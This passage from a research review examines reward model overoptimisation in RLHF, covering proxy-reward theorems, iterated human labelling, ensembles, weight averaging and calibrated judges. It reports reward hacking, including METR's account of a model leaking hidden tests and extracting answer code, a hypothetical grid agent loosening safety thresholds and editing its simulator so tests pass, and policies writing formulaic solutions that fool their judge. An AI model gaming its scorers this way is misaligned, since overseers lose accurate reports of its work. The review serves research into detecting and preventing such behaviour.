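That test covers only one kind of judging. Each model read ten solutions to a problem, only one of them correct, and a solution's score was the average probability the model gave to the tokens of its final answer. The Qwen models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters picked the correct solution 27%, 33%, 40% and 39% of the time, against 10% for guessing. When the 7-billion-parameter model had to grade the solutions in writing instead, it picked the correct one only 13% of the time. What improves with mathematical skill is therefore mostly the ability to predict the right answer, and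 less the ability to find the fault in a wrong one.

If a judge improves along with the policy, it can recognise more of the policy's better answers, so the range of capability it can judge rises with the policy's. But a judge that scores by its own expectations will also approve mistakes it would have made itself. Suppose the policy's error rate falls from 40% to 20%, and the judge shares half of the policy's mistakes both times. The wrong answers it approves fall from 20% to 10% of all answers, but it still misses half of the policy's remaining mistakes, and training will not remove the ones it misses.

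A single model can also get better at judging solutions while getting worse at solving problems. In the same paper, the 7-billion-parameter model was trained to be more confident in correct solutions than in wrong ones. After one round, its accuracy on a maths test rose from 71.2% to 75.0%, and its accuracy as a judge rose from 27% to 36%. After a second round, its accuracy as a judge rose to 39%, but its accuracy on the maths test fell to 71.4%.

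Creative writing has no right answer for a strong model to predict. Raychev and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold model's labels only 60% of the time before training on them and 83% afterwards, so most of its advantage over guessing came from the labels.

### A theorem about perfect optimisers

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies the extreme case of an agent that understands its environment completely and optimises its objective exactly. A designer fixes a proxy reward in advance. The agent then learns how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The paper calls these objectives consequentialist because both the proxy and the true reward depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brings it about.

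Marklund and colleagues define two baselines. The first, V₀, is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without knowledge of the environment or the reward. For example, an untrained robot that falls over and lies still is useless but does little harm. The second, V̄, is the best expected true reward an all-knowing agent can achieve while optimising a reward unrelated to what people want. They take V̄ to be near zero, because most ways of rearranging the world would be worthless to people. They call the result a catastrophe if the expected true reward falls below a threshold V† between the two baselines.

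Their main theorem gives the least information about the true reward that a proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

information ≥ (1/p) × D(V†, V̄ + σ/2).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimises an unrelated objective, and D is the KL divergence between two biased coins with those probabilities of heads. The quantity p measures how attainable outcomes are. In each environment the designer thinks possible, a fully informed agent could bring about a given outcome with some maximum probability. Averaging this maximum over those environments gives one number per outcome, and p is the largest of these numbers.

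A simple case shows where 1/p comes from. Suppose all possible outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, and the environment makes only one group reachable. The designer doesn't know which group, but the agent finds out and picks the reachable outcome with the highest proxy reward. If the proxy contains no information about that group, the chosen outcome is no better than a random one. To be safe, the proxy therefore has to rank a good outcome first in most of the million groups, which takes about D bits per group.

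If the threshold is 0.5 and V̄ + σ/2 is 0.001, D is about 4 bits, so a million groups require 4 million bits. A label on a pair of answers carries at most one bit, so the 64,832 labels from the summarisation project supply less than 2% of that. If p is one in a billion, 4 billion bits are needed.

The same paper also proves that limited optimisation can increase true reward. Suppose the agent starts from the uninformed policies that do best on average and reweights them by expected proxy reward, as under a KL penalty, rather than choosing the policy with the highest proxy reward. The strength of optimisation is λ, which takes the place of 1/β. For small λ, the expected true reward changes by roughly λ times the covariance between proxy and true reward across the starting policies, so a little optimisation helps if this covariance is positive on average. Marklund and colleagues prove that,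 however few bits the designer can provide, some proxy and some λ beat V₀, as long as the starting policies sometimes differ in true reward.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely policies. Of these, 499 have a true reward of 0.6 and a proxy reward of 1, 500 have a true reward of 0.4 and a proxy reward of 0, and one has a true reward of 0 but a proxy reward of 3. The expected true reward starts at 0.50, rises to 0.54 when λ is 1, then falls to 0.33 when λ is 3 and to 0.01 when λ is 5. The proxy is right about 999 of the 1,000 policies, which is enough to guide a weak optimiser, but a strong one almost always chooses the last policy. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law, and Gao and colleagues' curves rise and fall in the same way. But the theorem shows only that a safe amount of optimisation exists, not how to find it or how much good it would do.

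### How well the assumptions hold

The theorem assumes that the true reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other. But the tests on new subjects and new wording showed that reward models can generalise from some outcomes to others. A second version of the theorem therefore groups outcomes with equal reward into categories and allows the proxy to generalise perfectly within each category. The formula stays the same, but p now measures how reliably an informed agent can reach some outcome in a given category.

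This change could greatly weaken the result. If "the power grid keeps running normally" is a category, a capable agent can almost always reach it, so p is close to one and the requirement falls to a few bits. Marklund and colleagues argue that p stays tiny, but they assume that the outcomes in a category are either all attainable or all unattainable. This is hard to accept for broad categories, because an agent that can't produce one exact record of a normal day on the grid can usually produce another.

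The hard part is then describing the category. In the paper's example, a coding agent manages a power grid, and its proxy counts outages and checks that the code passes simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which reduces outages, and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. This grid scores at least as well on the proxy as one that is running well. The argument for catastrophe is much stronger if every description short enough to write down or learn also admits outcomes like this one. The theorem assumes something close to that without proving it.

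The amount of information required is also less certain than the paper suggests. Marklund and colleagues say specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and a safe proxy might need millions or billions of them. But the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one in a million is safe, 20 bits are enough, however long a full description would be. A reward model also gets information about human preferences from the text its language model was trained on, and this can far exceed the information in its labels.

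The theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent of which outcomes are attainable. People have built much of their surroundings so that acceptable outcomes are easy to reach, so a real agent has better odds than the theorem implies. Competition or sabotage could worsen those odds.

Whether a reward model counts as consequentialist depends on what it scores. One that scores the text of a proposed plan evaluates the agent's action directly, before the plan is carried out. One that scores the final state of a long task fits the theorem better. Real policies are also far from exact optimisers, and developers usually stop training early and freeze the policy. Marklund and colleagues don't establish when a frozen system is safe, and their theorem doesn't cover objectives that the designer keeps correcting while the agent learns.

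Their definition of catastrophe is also broad. The threshold can be as high as V₀, so an agent that does slightly worse than one that does nothing useful can count as catastrophic. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar test for reward hacking.

### Scoring errors in software tasks

Present systems find errors in the programs that score them, even though they are not perfect optimisers. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

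| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, though it believes prompts and task wording also affect the rate. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in the suite are meant to take 16 hours or more, so high estimates are based on very little data.

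Stronger models don't always cheat more. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' scores on tests they could see and tests they couldn't. Almost all did well on the visible tests, but the stronger models' scores dropped less on the hidden ones, apparently because these models were better at working out what the software was supposed to do. Even the strongest models scored somewhat lower on the hidden tests.

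The two findings are compatible if a system cheats mainly when it can't do the task properly. A more capable system would then succeed honestly more often on tasks within its ability, and cheat successfully more often on harder ones. METR's data fits this, because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks.

This evidence concerns task scorers, which are programs and hidden tests, not learned reward models. Unless developers have left a file containing the answer within reach, a policy can exploit a reward model only by producing an output that the model overrates. METR's results show that a capable system can search for weaknesses in its scorer while doing a task, whereas the policies in Gao and colleagues' experiments found the reward model's errors only through trial and selection.

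## Can fresh human feedback keep the reward model accurate as the policy improves?

A reward model trained on a single batch of labels stays fixed while the policy moves away from that data. Developers can avoid this by repeating the training pipeline in a loop. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a formal version in which each round adds a newly labelled pair of answers from the current policy, refits the reward model to all the data collected so far and trains the policy further. The range of capabilities the reward model is trained on therefore moves with the policy.

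A single batch from the starting model contains few high-scoring outputs, as *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) points out, so the reward model's scores become unreliable at the top of the scale. New labels can cover that range, but they are slow and expensive to collect.

### Endless volleys in Pong

Christiano and colleagues collected labels throughout training, and also tested collecting them all at the start. On Pong, an Atari game of table tennis, the agent trained on early labels sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score. It kept the ball in play with extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves.

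The labels in this test came from the game's real score, so human error can't explain the failure. Christiano and colleagues attribute it to the change in the agent's play during training, which meant the reward model learned only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong loses nearly every point, so the early clips presumably taught the reward model much more about losing points than about winning them.

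In their main experiments, labels came about half as often each time the number of training steps doubled, so each doubling got roughly the same number of labels. That schedule suits a policy that changes more slowly as it learns. The labels were also cheap. People compared clips of one or two seconds, and 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

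### Weekly updates for a chat assistant

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic collected fresh human feedback as they improved language models of up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. The team collected these preferences first from its initial models, then from best-of-n sampling against early reward models, and finally from policies trained with reinforcement learning. In this last stage, it replaced both the policies and the reward models about once a week.

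Crowdworkers preferred the policies from the weekly loop to those trained only on the earlier data. A separate comparison with dataset size held fixed supported this, so the benefit did not come only from having more labels. The new data also contained more high-quality responses, but Bai and colleagues judged quality with their own reward models, which are least reliable on such responses.

They also tested how long a reward model stays accurate without new labels. They split the earlier data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one while the other scored the results. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores than the other. Since both halves of the data came from the same policies, the two models probably shared many errors, so their scores may have become wrong before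 they diverged.

### Overoptimisation in repeated rounds

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh labels prevents overoptimisation or only postpones it. The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, proxy reward models with 70 million parameters and a policy with 410 million. In each of four rounds, the policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions and the gold model labelled them. The researchers then trained a new proxy and optimised the policy against it for 6,000 steps of PPO. They repeated nearly every version of the experiment eight times.

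When the team pooled the labels from all rounds and restarted the policy from its original version each time, the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with every round. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point, but by the fourth it stayed positive at such distances. Most methods gained little after the third round, and slight overoptimisation remained in every version after the fourth.

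Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, because averages can hide disagreement about the highest-scoring answers. In each round, the distributions grew more alike until the policy's answers resembled those in the preference data, then diverged as the policy moved further from that data. This fits the weak form of the claim, because new labels extended the range in which the proxy was accurate, but the proxy was still inaccurate outside it.

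Pooling the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the newest ones or a fixed-size sample from every round. Part of this advantage comes from having more data, since the pooled set had grown to 4,000 labels by the fourth round. But a proxy trained on only the newest 1,000 labels did much better than the first-round proxy, which was trained on the same number, so it also matters which round the labels come from.

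Old labels also stop the reward model from forgetting what it learned in earlier rounds. Suppose a policy learns to pad its answers, and the reward model learns from the next round of labels to penalise padding. The policy switches to flattery, so the round after that contains flattering answers but hardly any padded ones. A reward model trained only on the newest labels could start rewarding padding again. Keeping the old labels in the training data means the reward model has to penalise both padding and flattery.

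The starting policy mattered as much as the data. Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable. When the team instead continued training the latest policy, that policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Its answers had also become less varied, which leaves labellers with less to compare. Starting from a blend of the old and new policies' weights gave steady improvement on average, but runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

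Alternating between refitting the reward model and retraining the policy is not guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues connect this loop to a theorem about predictions that change what they predict. A reward model is stable if refitting it to the outputs of the policy trained against it reproduces the same reward model. Repeated refitting converges quickly to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point), and if a small change in the reward model changes the policy's outputs only slightly. PPO generally breaks the last condition, because a small change in the scores can lead to a very different policy.

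All the models in this study were small, and the gold model's judgements never varied. The first-round proxy was probably also a weak baseline, since Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Later rounds may help less when the first reward model is already good.

### The cost of new labels

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of collecting labels to train a 9-billion-parameter policy at Google DeepMind. The offline method collects every label from the starting policy. The periodic method collects 25,600 labels at a time, then retrains the policy and reward model from their starting points on all the data so far. The online method updates both models after every 64 labels. The fourth method is also online, but it estimates the reward model's uncertainty and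 collects labels on the pairs where the reward model's predictions vary most.

All three alternatives did much better than the offline method, and the fourth did best. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the offline method with 200,000. One prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative. The most uncertain comparison was between "positive" and "Neutral.", and the least uncertain was between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", where a label would have been wasted.

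Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels used this way would match a billion used offline. They measured the tenfold saving, but this thousandfold saving depends on extending the offline curve to 5,000 times the amount of data they had, using a formula in which both methods' win rates eventually approach 100%.

Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed, even though they kept receiving fresh labels. Adding a small constant to the training signal fixed this. The signal is normally the predicted probability that one answer beats the other, minus one half. If the better answer has a predicted 80% chance of winning, the two answers get signals of +0.3 and −0.3. A constant of 0.05, for example, makes them +0.35 and −0.25, so training pushes answers up slightly more than it pushes them down. Asghari and colleagues do not explain why this works, so the collapse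 may have had little to do with the reward model's accuracy.

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) reduces the number of labels needed by choosing which prompts to get them for. The method samples 20 answers to each prompt and has several reward models vote for the best. It requests a label if the votes are split, and uses the reward models' own choice as the label if they mostly agree. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, this reached a win rate of 44.4% on a standard chat benchmark using 18,300 labels. SEA, an earlier method, needed 27,300 labels to reach the same win rate, and online DPO reached 40.5% with 38,400. The experiment was run only once at this size. With a smaller policy, choosing prompts at random gave worse results for the same number of labels, so disagreement between reward models is useful for deciding which prompts to label.

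Methods that request labels only where reward models disagree will miss errors that all the models share, so a developer would still need to label some randomly chosen prompts. AERO limits the harm from such errors by using its own labels to train only the policy, not the reward models. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) instead updates the reward model during policy training, using the policy's responses and the reward model's own scores but no new human labels. That can make better use of what the reward model has already learned, but it provides no outside evidence to reveal the model's mistakes.

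In the experiments by Wolf, Asghari, Singhal and their colleagues, a fixed reward model provided the labels instead of people, which made them instant and free. If a person needed five minutes to compare two long answers, 20,000 labels would take 1,667 hours. Updating after every 64 labels would also require 64 people to be available at once, and the 313 updates would still take at least 26 hours.

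Some developers use the same substitute in real training. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) explain that open-source groups usually can't afford online human feedback, so the paper uses a preference model trained on public datasets to do the labelling. This keeps the data up to date with the policy, but the range of capabilities the labelling model was trained on stays fixed.

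### The low-stakes argument

*Low-stakes alignment* (2021), by Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, gives a general argument for relying on new data. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect data and retrain is important. When its inputs change, the system may perform badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses add up. The developer therefore needs a good way to judge the system's current decisions, but doesn't have to anticipate every future situation.

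Suppose the system makes T decisions. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, and let k be the delay, measured in decisions, before the system has learned from its latest data. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always acts as its developers intend, to roughly

ρ × k × √T.

The loss per decision is then ρk/√T, which shrinks as the system makes more decisions. With a million decisions, a maximum loss of 1 per decision and a delay of 10, the average loss is about 0.01. With a delay of 1,000, the average equals the maximum of 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out. If the delay doubles, the system needs four times as many decisions to reach the same average.

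The argument first splits the total loss into separate losses for each decision. It starts with the outcome if every decision were right, then replaces the right decisions with the actual ones, one at a time. Each replacement changes the outcome's value by the loss on that decision, and the last one gives the actual outcome. Online learning theory then gives an upper bound on the sum of these losses for a system that learns as it goes.

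That theory assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. Christiano expects neural networks to behave similarly in practice, but says he would change his mind if experiments showed otherwise. Wolf and colleagues' results are mild evidence against his view, because a policy that had overoptimised did not recover when the team kept training it on new labels. But restarting from an earlier version avoided the problem, and developers can usually do that.

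The argument implies that the weak form of the claim may be enough for reward models. A reward model doesn't need to be accurate on the outputs of much more capable policies if developers will label those outputs before its errors do much harm. This depends on labels arriving quickly, the policy improving in small steps, errors being reversible and human judgements being reliable.

### When the policy outruns its labels

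Labels are always for outputs from a slightly older policy, so the reward model needs some accuracy beyond its data, as the strong form claims. Suppose we measure a policy's ability in points, and the reward model stays accurate up to 10 points above the newest outputs in its data. Labels arrive four days after the outputs are sampled, and the team refits the reward model every three days. The newest outputs in its data are then four days old just after a refit and seven days old just before the next.

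| Policy's improvement per day | Lead over the data just after a refit | Lead just before the next refit | Time outside the accurate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4 points | 7 points | None |
| 2 points | 8 points | 14 points | Two-thirds |
| 3 points | 12 points | 21 points | All |

The fastest safe rate is 10/7, or about 1.4 points a day. Refitting continuously would raise it only to 2.5 points a day, because the labels would still take four days. A team whose labels arrive slowly therefore has to slow down training or pause it between rounds.

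The table also assumes that the policy keeps improving at the same rate outside the range where the reward model is accurate. In practice, the policy would start to overoptimise. The next labels would then mostly come from comparing overrated answers with each other, so the reward model would learn little about the better answers the policy could have learned to write.

### Gradual progress and fast progress

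Within a training run, developers can pause to collect new labels before the policy changes much. They have less control over the size of the change when they switch to a new language model much more capable than the one that produced the old preference data. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that general capabilities will not make large sudden jumps if inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. If this holds, developers could test their methods on each generation of systems and find flawed assumptions as they appear. They could also prepare for the next few increases in scale without needing a method that works at any level of capability.

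This assumption limits how much a system improves for a given increase in inputs, but not how much it improves per day. Shah and colleagues also consider it plausible that AI systems will automate research and speed up their own development, which would leave very little time to notice and fix problems. In the example above, a policy that starts at 1 point a day and doubles its rate every two months passes the safe limit after about a month, even though its progress is smooth. Shah and colleagues propose having AI systems do more of the safety work. That could shorten the delay, but the labels would then depend on the accuracy of those systems.

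Behaviour can also change suddenly while general capability grows smoothly. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, agents switched abruptly to harmful strategies as their networks grew. A new round of labels can correct such a switch only after it has happened.

### Errors that retraining can't undo

Most outputs sampled while training a chat assistant have no effect outside training. If the reward model overrates a bad summary, the developer can label it, refit the reward model and go back to an earlier policy. Even after release, the same summary does limited harm. But an agent that can delete files, spend money or change the software that trains it may do more damage in one action than later retraining can repair. Christiano's definition excludes such cases and also requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or take resources away from people.

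When the stakes are high, accuracy on current outputs isn't enough, because samples of those outputs can miss rare failures. Suppose a policy does something harmful in one output out of 10,000, and each round of labelling covers 1,000 pairs. The chance that at least one of those 2,000 outputs is harmful is only 18%. Missing the failure for several rounds hardly affects average performance if each instance does little harm. But if a single instance could be disastrous, the developer has to find the failure before release, and ordinary samples of the policy's outputs are an inefficient way to look for it.

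The argument also assumes that judgements are accurate. In the formal version, the developer can compute the value of every decision exactly. If people can't tell which of two outputs is better, the reward model will learn their mistakes from the new labels, however quickly those labels arrive. Christiano warns that even if every decision is small, a situation could become dangerous in this way, through thousands of small changes for the worse that people don't understand.

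## Which changes to the reward model make it hold up for longer?

Researchers have also tried to build more robust reward models from the labels they already have, by combining several models, changing how a single model learns, or searching for a model's mistakes before training the policy. For tasks where a program can check the answer, some developers have stopped using a learned score.

### Ensembles

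An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same answer. If one badly overrates the answer, the others may not, and their disagreement is a warning. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple λ of the variance from the average.

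Suppose five reward models give one answer scores of 1.9, 2, 2, 2 and 2.1, and another answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 9. The second answer has the higher average, 2.6 to 2.0, because of a single outlier. The first has the higher minimum, 1.9 to 1. Subtracting the variance from the average, with λ = 0.5, gives the first answer about 2.0 and the second −2.5. Taking the minimum and subtracting the variance are both cautious rules, and they are a practical counterpart to the pessimistic scores that Zhu and colleagues analysed.

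Coste and colleagues used the same design as Gao and colleagues, with a policy of 1.4 billion parameters and a gold model of 7 billion. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same data, differing only in the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. They repeated the experiments with a quarter of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement between people.

With best-of-n, neither cautious rule led to overoptimisation at up to 12,500 samples, but averaging did when the labels were noisy. Ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with single reward models. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it for the 3,000 steps of the experiment without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward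 model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which considerably limited the gold reward.

Taking the lowest score in an ensemble can fail because the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary for each prompt. If one member's scores are all 10 points below the others', the lowest score always comes from that member, and the ensemble behaves like a single reward model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) avoid this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the two scores in each pair of responses towards a sum of zero.

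### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble helps only with errors that its members don't share. Suppose half the variance of each member's error comes from a mistake they all make, and the other half is independent. Averaging five members reduces the total variance by 40%, but adding more can't reduce it by more than 50%, because the shared mistake remains and the policy can still exploit it.

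Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much of their error reward models have in common. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference data, which produced 25 reward models of each size. Models of the same size were almost equally accurate on pairs like those in the training data. But when two of them with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 answers, they gave their highest scores to different answers more than half the time.

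Reward models that shared their pretraining agreed more and overrated the same answers, so ensembles worked better when their members had different pretraining. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time. An ensemble with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and one with different pretraining raised it to 90%.

A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged these comparisons. A separate language model found more reward hacking in the policies trained with reinforcement learning than the larger reward model had. The larger reward model had presumably learned some of the same mistakes from the data as the reward models used to train the policies.

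Even the ensembles whose members were pretrained differently rewarded five kinds of hack. In the chat data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were in list form, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much text from the post. When the reward measured factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because fewer details leave less room for error. All the members favoured these changes, so a cautious rule had little disagreement to penalise.

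Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty well in close comparisons but underestimate it for answers far from the training data, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Disagreement among the members is therefore least reliable as a warning when the policy has moved well outside the capability range.

Coste and colleagues' results may also have been more encouraging because they flipped labels at random, and random errors tend to affect each ensemble member differently. People's errors are often systematic, such as a preference for longer answers, and every member trained on their labels can learn the same bias.

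An ensemble of five reward models also takes about five times the memory and computing power of one. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes estimating uncertainty from a single reward model for this reason. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews ensembles that need less memory and computing power, including several output layers on one shared network and several LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a shared model. In one comparison it cites, the adapters prevented reward hacking better than the output layers did. But ensemble members that share most of their weights probably make most of the same errors.

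### Averaging the weights

Another approach merges several reward models into one, so scoring an answer takes no more compute than with a single model. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tune several copies of one pretrained language model as reward models. They train each copy on the same preference data, but in a different order and with slightly different training settings. Each weight in the merged model is the mean of the corresponding weights in the copies.

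Averaging the weights of two neural networks normally produces a useless network, because the same weight can do different things in each. It works here because the copies share their pretraining and their weights stay close enough to remain compatible. On unfamiliar data, a blend of two copies was at least as accurate as the average of their separate accuracies, weighted in the same proportions as the blend.

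On summarisation, a policy trained against the merged reward model beat one trained against a single reward model 79.4% of the time, as judged by another model. Merging more copies, up to ten, delayed the collapse in reward from a separate control model but did not prevent it.

Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging the weights of several copies of a reward model keeps what all the copies learned and dilutes what only one learned, such as a mislabelled pair it had memorised. They found that an ensemble of separate models memorises the wrong labels. Coste and colleagues, however, found that ensembles helped most when the labels were noisy. The two findings are compatible, because an ensemble can memorise wrong labels in its training data and still average out some of their effects on new answers.

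Averaging the weights of several reward models can't remove a bias that all of them have learned, such as a preference for longer responses. The models must also share the same pretraining, so this method can't combine the differently pretrained models that made Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles more robust.

### Keeping the language model's knowledge

Reward models can also lose useful knowledge while learning to score. Developers usually replace a language model's output layer with a new one that starts from random values. Early in training, this layer sends back poor signals that can distort the hidden representation built up in pretraining. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the original output layer alongside the new one. The network learns to score answers and to generate text from the same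 hidden representation, using the combined loss

(1 − α) × reward loss + α × text-generation loss.

The constant α sets how much weight text generation gets. The version that worked most reliably trains the network to produce the preferred answer in each pair, so it needs no extra data or second reward model.

The table shows accuracy after training on 400,000 or 40,000 preference pairs from one dataset. HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench are separate datasets not used in training.

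| Method | Familiar pairs (400,000) | HHH-Alignment (400,000) | HHH-Alignment (40,000) | MT-Bench (400,000) | MT-Bench (40,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train only the new output layer | 63.8% | 66.4% | 68.6% | 69.5% | 68.2% |
| Ordinary reward model | 72.1% | 73.4% | 70.3% | 71.2% | 69.1% |
| Ensemble of three | 72.8% | 76.8% | 72.2% | 73.7% | 71.1% |
| Add text-generation loss | 73.2% | 79.8% | 78.7% | 73.4% | 73.0% |

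The new loss improved accuracy by about one point on familiar pairs, but by six to eight points on HHH-Alignment. The ensemble did slightly better on MT-Bench with the larger training set. Training only the new output layer, which leaves the hidden representation unchanged, usually gave the worst results, so the network needs to adapt to the preference data.

Yang and colleagues also optimised policies against their reward models. With best-of-405 sampling and 7-billion-parameter reward models, the gold reward rose by 1.5 with the new loss and 0.5 without it. With PPO, the gold reward fell under the ordinary reward models but kept rising under the new ones. These experiments don't rule out a later decline, because best-of-405 reaches a KL divergence of only about 5 nats, and PPO made a single pass through 20,000 training samples. Gao and colleagues tested best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples.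 The gold model was also trained on the same collection of preference data as the proxies, and may share some of their biases.

### Searching for mistakes in advance

Developers can use adversarial training to find answers that the reward model overrates before they train the real policy. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use reinforcement learning to train a separate policy to write poor, unusual answers that the reward model scores highly. They then add these answers to the reward model's training data. They found such answers even for a reward model with 340 billion parameters, so size alone does not prevent these errors. In experiments with synthetic and real data, retraining on the answers made later policy training more stable.

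This method is better suited to rare failures than labelling ordinary outputs is, because it searches for them directly. But it needs an independent way to tell that a high-scoring answer is bad. If it wrongly treats unfamiliar good answers as bad, the reward model will learn to reject the improvements that training is meant to produce. It also corrects only the kinds of mistake the search finds, and a more capable policy may find others.

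### Calibrated judges

A judge is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* describes a judge that stayed nearly calibrated while a small policy trained against it.

The judge has 26 billion parameters and answers one question: is the final answer to this maths problem correct? It doesn't write out any reasoning. Instead, the researchers read off the probability it gives to "correct", averaged over both orders of the two options to cancel out any preference for the first. They then adjust the result with two constants:

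adjusted log-odds = 1.036 × original log-odds − 0.556,

where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). This turns an original probability of 80% into 71%. The team fitted the constants to 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models and kept them fixed during training.

Over 100 steps, the policy wrote 25,600 answers. The team compared the judge's probabilities with the answer key, which the judge never saw. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout. If the policy had been learning to fool the judge, the reward should have risen relative to accuracy. The policy's score on a standard maths test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as with rewards from the answer key (76.9%). With random rewards it reached only 72.8%.

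The judge did worse on hard problems. In a separate run, the team trained the policy on the 1,758 problems it mostly failed. The judge gave the policy's answers a 28% chance of being correct on average, but only 17% were. The change in difficulty probably explains much of this gap. About 36% of the answers used to fit the constants were correct, so the judge's estimates were too low on the full set of problems, where the policy usually succeeded, and too high on the hard ones. The share of wrong answers the judge accepted stayed at 9–10%, so the policy did not appear to be exploiting this error.

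These results are encouraging, but the test was easy. The judge was about 15 times the size of the policy, the training runs were short, and the team did each run only once. The company that built the judge also ran the study. All the training was on maths problems with checkable answers, and the judge was less reliable on code. When it gave an unadjusted probability above 90% that a program was correct, it was right only 74% of the time, probably because it could read the program but not run it.

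### Mixing in known answers

A policy can improve for a long time before it starts exploiting the judge's errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on grade-school maths problems, using the same model as the judge. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as when the reward came from an answer key.

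With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned to write formulaic solutions that asserted the answer must be right or repeated it over and over, and the judge tended to accept them.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities from four judges, the policy itself and three models from other developers. Averaging logarithms weights a confident "No" heavily. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the reward is the same as from a single judge giving it 31%. Accuracy still collapsed, because the policy found solutions that most of the judges accepted. Models from different developers can therefore share a weakness, as the ensemble members did in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

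Showing the judge the correct answer for some of the prompts worked much better. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge had answers for 10% of prompts, and declined only slightly with 1%. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these examples keep the judge's standard of correctness stable and remove the advantage of using a trick on every prompt.

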